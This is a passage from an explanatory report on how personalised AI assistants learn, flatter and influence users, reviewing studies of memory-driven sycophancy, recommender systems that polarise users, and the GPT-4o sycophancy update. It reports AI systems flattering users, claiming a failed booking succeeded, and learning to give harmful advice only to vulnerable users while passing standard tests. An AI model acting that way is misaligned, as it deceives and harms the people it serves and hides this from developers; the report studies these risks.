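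The model assumes that tastes follow this rule and contains no measurements of people. A step size of 0.5 is very large. With a step size of 0.01, it would take about 70 showings to bring her from 40 degrees to 23. People also get bored, which would push them the other way. Dean and Morgenstern cite research from 2003 suggesting that users quickly tire of very similar recommendations.

Data from a working recommender can't easily show whether the system is changing its users or just getting to know them, because we would expect ratings to rise in either case. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations provides some indirect evidence of a loop in what people believe. In conversations where Claude risked giving someone a false picture of the world, the person usually asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and most groups of these conversations escalated.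 Conversations in which people left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude mostly stayed at the same level. These findings fit a loop for beliefs better than one for preferences, though a transcript can't show whether the person would have gone just as far without Claude's agreement.

### When a guess becomes a fact

An assistant that keeps a written profile of a user can end up treating a guess as a fact. In the two-customer example, a customer who named the cheaper laptop had a 0.73 probability of putting price first. If the assistant stores that probability, two contrary answers will change its recommendation. If it instead writes "puts price first" in her profile and later treats the note as 99 per cent certain, one contrary answer lowers the probability only to 0.97, and it takes five in a row to change the recommendation. She may never get the chance to give five contrary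 answers if the assistant now shows her only cheap laptops.

Models sometimes guess wrong. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe the political views of 38 students after two weeks of chats with each. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 per cent. In the other cases, the models were wrong or declined to guess. Declining is the safer failure because it leaves nothing false in the profile.

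A correct note can also mislead. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants with long-term memory ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires. If the student's profile says "needs a light laptop for lectures", the assistant should ignore the note when she asks about a desktop computer for her brother, and replace it when she graduates and starts working at home. When she wants a second laptop that will stay in her room, the note is still true but should not decide the purchase.

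Some memories are false from the start. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants go along with a user who refers to a memory they never stored. The student might say, "As I told you, I only buy refurbished machines," when she never told the assistant that. An assistant that agrees gives her a false record of her own preferences that seems to come from a neutral source.

### Agreement that grows with personal context

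Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, often increases when a model knows more about the user. Jain and colleagues tested this with the chats of the same 38 students, who had sent an average of 90 messages each. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged that each writer behaved badly, rewrote them so that any student might have told them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a profile that a model had written from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

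| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history | Change with written profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The profile contained less information than the chats it came from, yet it had a much larger effect in three of the five models. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise and the chat history did not. Some models may have treated "personalise" as "take the user's side". If so, developers could address the problem by changing the instruction, which is easier than doing without memory. Two models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user,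 so length alone accounts for part of the effect. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either kind of personal context.

The researchers also asked the students to rate how closely short explanations of government policies reflected their own political views. Chat history made no difference on average. But where a model had guessed a student's views accurately, its explanations moved towards those views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. People would disagree about whether this is good service or an echo chamber.

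Two later studies support the finding that memory increases agreement. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions, with and without stored memories. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five, although about 30 per cent of replies still failed the test. The model that judged the replies was given the memories even when the assistant was not, so it may have mistaken a chance match with them for sycophancy in some of these cases.

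Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right, which many such tests don't do. They labelled 3,298 messages, each written for an invented user, according to whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Across 14 models, putting the matching user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it, so personal talk seems to make models more agreeable even when it comes from someone else.

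Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 7-point figure is not directly comparable with Jain and colleagues' much larger ones. The 7 points are an average over many models and kinds of claim. Each of Jain and colleagues' percentages in the table is for a single model, tested on ten stories in which Reddit readers had already found the writer at fault. Together, the studies make it likely that personal context increases sycophancy in many models, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the instructions.

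Users can't count on a model's written reasoning to show that it tailored an answer to them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), about half the answers matched a preference hidden in material such as a profile, emails or notes, often with no mention in the reasoning of a decision to tailor them.

### Does agreeable advice change decisions?

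Unlike these tests, which all measured what models write, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured what people do. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

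The ordinary model was already sycophantic, making 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, chatting with it left participants who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. The more sycophantic model reduced this effect but did not drive people further apart than having no chat. In an expert survey, 82 per cent of the 249 researchers predicted that the ordinary model would drive the two sides further apart, as it should if flattery entrenches people.

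The chat apparently contained enough information to outweigh the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. But bringing people's choices closer together is influence too. If a participant meant to give away half her money but gave a third after the chat, no correct answer can show that her choice improved. Participants felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but confidence is poor evidence, as the analysts who worked with Claude Code showed.

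The result is evidence against the simplest worry about sycophancy, and it is more informative than a comparison between two chatbots because it included a group that had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann mention one such two-chatbot comparison, in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a quarrel than people who talked to an AI that challenged them. Without a third group that used no AI, that comparison can't show which AI changed people's willingness.

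However, each chat in the 30-task experiment covered a single task, so the experiment did not test an assistant with months of information about its user. Frequent AI users were, if anything, drawn together more than others, which gives no sign that experience makes people more vulnerable. But using AI often is different from using an assistant that has a detailed profile of the user.

### Distortion in real conversations

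Sharma and colleagues looked for influence in everyday use, drawing on conversations from one week in December 2025. They filtered out those with little bearing on the question, then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the rest for their potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. To be rated severe, a conversation had to show, for example, Claude confirming a delusion or a person handing over many of her decisions.

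Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on the study, gives rates of one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions, with milder forms in one in every 50 to 70 conversations. The risk varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

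The potential for false beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what people already thought, and seldom from Claude inventing facts. In conversations about values, users asked questions like "Am I wrong?" and Claude judged their partners or relatives without asking the users what mattered to them. Users rarely pushed back.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a person appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018 per cent, the person had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, the category closest to a preference shift. But their method could hardly have found one, because it relied on people noticing the change and saying so in the same conversation, and someone whose values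 have changed may see nothing wrong.

The true rates could be higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude. They could also be lower, because a language model, Claude, did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The study also had no comparison group of people without an assistant. A person who ended a relationship after Claude called her partner toxic might have heard the same from a friend. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not measure what memory or a profile added.

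In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which is a concern for developers who train on such ratings. Conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements were rated below average. These lower ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified such cases by the person's expressions of regret.

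The ratings seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less and found it less useful. People may value agreement about a breakup more than agreement about a stock forecast, or the study's ordinary chatbot may already have flattered them as much as they liked. The Claude ratings aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because nobody saw a less agreeable reply to the same message.

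### Persuasion with a profile

A persuader who knows what someone cares about can choose the argument most likely to work on her. The student gives price a weight of 0.3, lightness 0.2 and battery life 0.5, which puts the cheaper laptop ahead by 7.2 to 6.8. Suppose a seller wants her to buy the lighter one and can raise enough doubt about any one feature of the cheaper laptop to lower its score on that feature by one point. Doubts about its lightness lower its total to 7.0, and doubts about its price lower it to 6.9, so she still buys it. Doubts about its battery life lower the total to 6.7, and she switches. A seller with her profile would know to attack the battery instead of having to guess.

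Her weights stay the same in this example. The seller uses them to change her beliefs, which changes her choice. A profile can therefore make an assistant more persuasive without causing a preference shift.

The advantage disappears if the profile is wrong. A seller who thought the customer cared most about lightness would criticize the wrong feature and lose the sale. The advantage also shrinks when one argument works on nearly everyone, because a seller can then use it without knowing anything about the customer.

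Experiments give mixed support for the idea. People in *Annie, Are You Okay?* felt more influenced by advice that drew on their own context, but this does not show how much their choices changed. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, people chose sponsored books more often when the descriptions were tailored, but flat descriptions of rival books were more strongly associated with sponsored choices. The researchers also did not randomly vary the tailoring.

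A cleaner test would randomly give the same persuader either the customer's own profile or a stranger's, much as Wang and colleagues compared each user's steering vector with another user's. If both profiles led to the same number of sales, then knowing the customer would not have helped the persuader.

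## Why training on user feedback can reward changing the user

Some developers train assistants on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the score comes from users, an assistant can raise it by serving them better or by making them easier to please. Training strengthens whichever behaviour raised the score, even if the developer didn't want users to change.

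Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. In a 2022 study of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest two reasons: more content may be available for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. For example, it is easier to recommend books to a reader who loves thrillers than to one who likes a bit of everything. A recommender can therefore raise its ratings if it can turn the second kind of reader into the first.

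In the personalisation loop, an assistant could accidentally change a user's taste by acting on a wrong guess. Training on user feedback can make such changes more common than they would be by chance, because the recommendations that cause them lead to higher scores.

### A decision process with a changing user

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

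- The states, s, describe the user's situation, such as which books she has read.
- The cognitive states, θ, cover everything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- The actions, a, are what the AI can do, such as recommend a particular book.
- The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that her situation becomes s′ and her cognitive state becomes θ′ after the AI takes action a.
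- The reward functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), give the score she would assign to a step in each cognitive state.

An action can affect θ′, so what the AI does now can determine which reward function scores its later actions. A change in θ may be only a change of belief or mood rather than a preference shift.

Suppose an assistant recommends one book a week to a reader for ten weeks, and she rates each book out of 10. Her tastes are broad and hard to predict, so the assistant's varied suggestions average 5. She gives the first two thrillers she reads only 2 each, but then she develops a taste for them and gives every later one 9.

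| Strategy | Weeks 1 and 2 | Weeks 3 to 10 | Total of her ratings | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied books | 5 each | 5 each | 50 | 50 |
| Thrillers only | 2 each | 9 each | 76 | 20 |

An assistant trained to maximise the total of her ratings would recommend thrillers. By her original tastes, this leaves her 30 points worse off. Carroll and colleagues call the total of her ratings the real-time reward, because her reward function at the time scores each step:

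Real-time reward = R_θ₀(week 1) + R_θ₁(week 2) + … + R_θ₉(week 10)

The total that judges every week by her original tastes uses R_θ₀ for all ten weeks. The right total to use depends on which changes in her tastes she could accept. But according to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally maximise something close to the real-time reward, because these systems count clicks and other engagement as they happen.

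Steering also has to earn more than the best service the assistant could offer without changing her. In this example, it does so only if the assistant would otherwise average less than 7.6. If the assistant learned her broad tastes well enough to average 8, it would earn 80 over ten weeks and have no reason to steer her. Better preference elicitation can therefore weaken the incentive to steer, although a more capable assistant may also be better at steering.

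### When changing the user pays

Compared with recommending varied books, steering earns three points less in each of the first two weeks and four points more in every week after that. Over three weeks, steering earns 13 points and varied books earn 15. Over four weeks, steering earns 22 and varied books earn 20. The incentive therefore depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead training counts rewards. With a horizon of three weeks or less, the assistant earns more by leaving her tastes alone. Discounting later rewards has a similar effect. If training counts each week's rating at less than about 0.66 times the value of the previous week's, steering earns less than varied books even over ten weeks.

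Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. By the third step his scores total +100, so the AI is rewarded overall for influencing him. They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon the highest-scoring strategy always changes the user, however much reward is lost at first.

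Shortening the horizon does not remove every incentive to influence the user. A recommender trained only on the next click may favour clickbait, which gets the click but makes users trust the recommender less. A longer horizon would count the clicks lost later, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Training on a single step can also reward influence if the user gives her rating after the AI has influenced her. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots, people compare replies after reading them, so being flattered or misled by a reply may affect how they rate it.

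Training across many sessions can have the same effect as a long horizon, even when each session is scored only on its own results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game. In each round, a learning program could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round and raised it by one point in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so they expected it to defect, and with basic training it almost always did.

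The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies from the highest-scoring fifth. In large groups, the programs now often cooperated, although the reward for each round hadn't changed. One reason was that earlier cooperation had raised programs' scores by the time the outer loop chose which to copy. Even without an outer loop, a standard method called Q-learning produced programs that cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

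Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender chose which type of article to put at the top of the page. They assumed that seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and that users returned more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. They ran the simulation 20 times with the outer loop and 20 times without.

Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without the loop, they changed users more when they predicted clicks with over 60 per cent accuracy, and less when their accuracy was below that.

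The audience also changed, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted of a single type of user. A recommender's average score can therefore rise because the people it served badly have left, even if it serves nobody better than before.

Companies may create a similar outer loop when they repeatedly compare versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best ratings. If each comparison lasts long enough for users to change, it can favour versions that change them, even if training scored each reply separately.

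The incentive also depends on the user. If the reader kept rating thrillers 2, recommending them would earn only 20 points in total. The assistant also needs some exploration to discover that steering works, because a single thriller only lowers her rating from 5 to 2. If it randomly picks a thriller in one week out of ten, only about one reader in a hundred would get thrillers in both of the first two weeks, but in a service with a million readers, that would be about 10,000 people.

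### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender with a long horizon, influenceable users and plenty of chances to explore. It made 30 recommendations to one user at a time, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and its reward depended on clicks. The five users had different tastes; the strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources.

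Some research has found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore assumed that articles from the opposing side raised a user's chance of clicking articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. The recommender received only the number of articles it had recommended from each source and the number the user had clicked.

The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward each action will eventually bring. With enough training, it can find the best strategy for a small problem like this. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which they now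 clicked more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed similar strategies with users it had not been trained on.

The recommender could not polarise the centrist user, and it mostly matched her existing tastes. This comparison suggests that the detour with the other users happened because of the recommender's effect on them. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering similarly, by asking whether a system's recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if it could not affect users.

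Polarising users did little to increase the score. A simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. A rough calculation shows why the gain could be small. If the strongly left-wing user saw 30 left-wing articles, she would click on 12 on average. If she instead saw 15 right-wing articles that raised her click rate for left-wing ones to the 75 per cent maximum, then saw 15 left-wing articles, she would click on an average of 1.5 right-wing and 11.25 left-wing articles, for a total of 12.75.

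Repeated training still led to the polarising strategy, because the score did not penalise changing users. A developer who compared only clicks might see little difference between this strategy and a harmless one.

In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues compared training a recommender for long-term engagement with training it for immediate engagement. Both kinds of training moved users towards the same preferences, so a recommender can change what users want even when it isn't rewarded for planning ahead. Training for long-term engagement moved users further, and the resulting recommender did 35 per cent worse on the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts.

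### Models that learned which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested language models instead of recommenders. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, whereas other methods need people to compare two replies to the same message.

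The researchers built four settings with a total of about 128,000 opening situations. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting harmful behaviour the user wanted to engage in | Encourage violence, drug use or theft | Perhaps nothing, as the user already wanted support |
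| Booking a trip | Hiding that the booking tool had failed | Claim the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | Beliefs about the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user's good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks | The choice to try it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Perhaps nothing, as the user already held the view |

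Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model has.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour by the model, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, in which only the vulnerable users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. The model also received background on each user that suggested whether they were easily led or independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the background did not describe vulnerable users as gullible.

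Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up only to harmful advice, while everyone else gives one only to sensible advice. A model that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving everyone sensible advice, which gets a thumbs-up 98 per cent of the time. If it can tell them apart, it can get a thumbs-up every time by giving harmful advice to the vulnerable users and sensible advice to the rest. Targeting vulnerable users raises its average by only two percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook the gain. An assistant with a detailed user model would have more information for telling the groups apart.

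Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After training with 2 per cent vulnerable users, the model scored about the same as before on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. The researchers suggest that general tests are less likely to trigger behaviour aimed at a narrow group of users. They also had a version trained with 10 per cent vulnerable users write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so anyone checking the reasoning would have had to question that justification.

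The experiment shows that training can teach a model to please people even when this harms them, but not that it can teach a model to change what they want. In the therapy setting, the user wanted encouragement from the start. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from longer-term goals. For example, a person trying to quit drugs may like hearing that one more time will do no harm. If she rates that reply straight away, her rating could reflect the short-term want even though the reply undermines her longer-term goal.

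The model also had little opportunity to learn a strategy like the one in the book example, where it accepts lower ratings now to get higher ones later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce much more harm than training over one or two steps.

### The objection to simulated users

The researchers chose how the artificial users in these experiments would respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarise people, and acknowledge that their model greatly simplifies how this happens. Krueger and colleagues assumed that exposure increases interest, and state that they designed their simulated users to change. The results therefore cannot show whether real people would respond in these ways, or how strongly.

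The simulations are better evidence about training. They test whether training produces systems that exploit users when there is a way to do so. It did with several algorithms, in both recommenders and chatbots, without anyone instructing the systems to manipulate people.

Testing whether real users can be influenced in this way requires experiments on people. The earlier experiments with random song recommendations and biased writing suggestions support the idea, but they measured effects soon after exposure, while the reader in the book example has to keep her new taste for eight more weeks.

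Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users rate harmful replies highly. They concede that their setup for advice on risky actions is unrealistic. The booking setting depends less on unusual users, because anyone who cannot see that a booking tool has failed may give a good rating to an assistant that claims it succeeded. A real user would probably discover the failure at the airport, after giving the rating.

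Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to mislead than paid evaluators, because a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its reply. However, the study by Wen and colleagues concerned false beliefs about answers and did not test whether anyone's preferences changed.

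It is also unclear whether real users reward flattery, since the thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave opposite results. Where users dislike flattery, training on their ratings would discourage it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case involving real users and their ratings. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first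 statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

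Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because users responded well. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly relying on the same kind of feedback to train the model and to approve it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in both training and the trial.

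The case supports the claim that user ratings can help push a widely used assistant towards sycophancy. It does not show that the ratings alone were responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its own explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also reports no measurements of whether the update changed what users wanted. The full release lasted only a few days, so any gradual shift would have had little time to develop.

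In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This could discourage flattery that users come to resent, much as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait. But it would not protect the reader in the book example, because changing her tastes improves her long-term satisfaction. In week ten, she would rate her book 9 if the assistant had changed her tastes and 5 if it had left them alone.

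## How elicited preferences are checked

High ratings can come from a user whose tastes the assistant has changed, so they do not prove that it learned what she originally wanted. Besides collecting ratings, developers can test the assistant's predictions against choices it has not seen, ask the user the same question twice, give her choices real consequences, or compare what she says with what she does. An assistant that steers its users can still do well on most of these tests.

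### Predicting choices the assistant has not seen

A held-out choice is one that researchers keep back from the assistant and use to test its predictions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a test of this kind with employees who each gave away a book and sent an AI agent to trade for another. Each person spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic scored the agents against these rankings. The agents put two books in the same order as the people they represented in 61 per cent of pairs.

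Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 (50 per cent) for a random order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But some books appeal to nearly everyone, so an agent that ignored the chat and ranked the books by general popularity would probably also beat 50 per cent. An agent's margin over that ranking, or over one based on somebody else's chat, measures how much it learned about the person it talked to.

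Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured such a margin in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. People in PRISM first rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in an AI's answers. They then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four language models answered the same message, and the person scored every answer. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

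The researchers held back some conversations and predicted which of two answers the person had scored higher. A pooled model, trained on everyone's ratings without information about the individual, was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added information about the person, or improved the pooled model instead.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
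|---|---|
| Add the person's stated priorities (four methods) | −0.23 to +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add requests the person wrote after other conversations, such as "shorter answers" | +0.13 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

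A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct pair in every 770. Of the personal additions, only the written requests had a confidence interval entirely above zero. The researchers did not correct the intervals for making 12 comparisons.

People differed in stable ways, most of all in how much they rewarded long answers. But six conversations were too few to measure one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. Simulated people with real differences of the same size produced correlations about as low. The small gains are therefore evidence only about short histories, and an assistant with years of data might do better.

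*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected more choices per person, asking each of 60 readers to choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the reader's other choices with 75.8 per cent accuracy, and training on 15 choices was enough for about 70 per cent. The best model of the majority's choices reached 67.7 per cent. The difference between 75.8 and 67.7 does not measure the benefit of personal data, because the first model predicted individual choices and the second predicted majority choices. A fair comparison would test both on the same reader's choices.

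The score also depends on how hard the held-out choices are. Later in the PRISM conversations, people compared two answers from the same model, which tend to be more alike than answers from different models. The pooled weights from the opening answers correctly predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8 per cent of these pairs.

A harder test is to go back to the same people much later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 of the PRISM participants after two years and had each talk to four versions of an AI without knowing which was which. The first was ordinary Llama 3.1, a small chat model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings but with a component added to the model for each individual. The fourth had a written description of the person in its prompt.

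| Version | Chosen as best after the opening reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary version | Weekly price people said they would pay, compared with the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with an individual component | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | | |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

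Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. The individual component added about 1.5 rating points, a statistically significant but small gain. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result, but both studies depend on the same original ratings, so neither independently confirms the other. The written description did badly largely because it led to shorter replies, and people tended to prefer longer ones.

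### How consistent the person is

Test-retest reliability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later. It limits how accurately any assistant can predict her choices, because she might choose differently on another day.

Suppose a customer picks the laptop she prefers 80 per cent of the time and the other one 20 per cent of the time. If her errors on two occasions are independent, she gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. An assistant that knew her preference exactly would match 80 per cent of her choices. The ceiling is higher than her retest rate because the assistant's match depends on one erratic answer, while the retest compares two. If r is the retest rate, the ceiling is

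(1 + √(2r − 1)) ÷ 2

This formula assumes that every question is equally hard for her. If some are easier than others, the ceiling lies between r and the formula's value. If the people in Project Swap had been as consistent as this customer, the agents' 61 per cent would have been a little over a third of the way from chance to the best possible score.

If a retest comes too soon, the person may remember her first answer and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. If it comes much later, her preferences may have changed, and a real change looks the same as an error.

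Kirk and colleagues used a quicker check. After the conversations, participants rated and ranked the four versions, and the version with the highest rating was also ranked first 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Both answers came from the same session, so the check does not test whether preferences stay the same over time. Participants may also have weighed different considerations when rating than when ranking, as people did when pricing and choosing in the gambling experiments.

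Kirk and colleagues also showed participants the description of their ideal AI that they had written two years before. Although 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, 46.8 per cent edited it when given the chance, mostly in small ways. Seeing the old description first makes agreement more likely, and people can easily keep endorsing a broad wish, such as one for accurate and polite answers. Asking people to write a new description before seeing the old one would be a stricter test.

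Answers can also change between occasions for good reasons. Chen and colleagues, citing Ghafouri et al. (2026) and Keswani et al. (2026), suggest that some variation in feedback comes from judgements that change from one occasion to the next. In their own analysis, the weight a person put on most features varied at least as much between her conversations as it did between people. People rewarded length more when they had written a long message or when the topic was controversial. A test that ignores the topic would wrongly record someone as unreliable if she wanted a long answer about immigration and a short one about pasta.

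The reasons people gave were much more repeatable than their estimated weights, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves of their conversations. This is partly because people reported their reasons directly, while the researchers had to infer the weights from a few ratings. Even so, a user may give the same reason every time and still make choices that don't follow it.

### Choices with real consequences

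People have more reason to think before they answer when a mistake will cost them money. Participants in *PRISM-X* lacked this incentive when they named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The rules were like those that rewarded honest prices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment, but the subscriptions were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by exaggerating. The order of the four versions by price may be more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because people who overstate their limits may do so for every version. The highest-priced version was also the highest-rated 72.3 per cent of the time.

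In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace experiment, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded the employees' own possessions for them without asking for approval. According to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace*, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and told participants only afterwards which one was real, so they had reason to take the interview seriously.

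The deals are poor evidence of what the participants wanted, because the agents made the decisions. If an agent buys its owner a snowboard, the purchase shows the agent's model of her preferences. Checking that model would require a decision from the owner, such as whether she would swap the snowboard for something else the agent could have bought.

People can still be influenced when their choices have real stakes. Students who played for money still reversed their preferences between bets, and readers who took home a real book still picked the sponsored one when a chatbot promoted it. So even a careful choice can reflect a preference that the assistant has just changed.

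### Comparing what people say with what they reward

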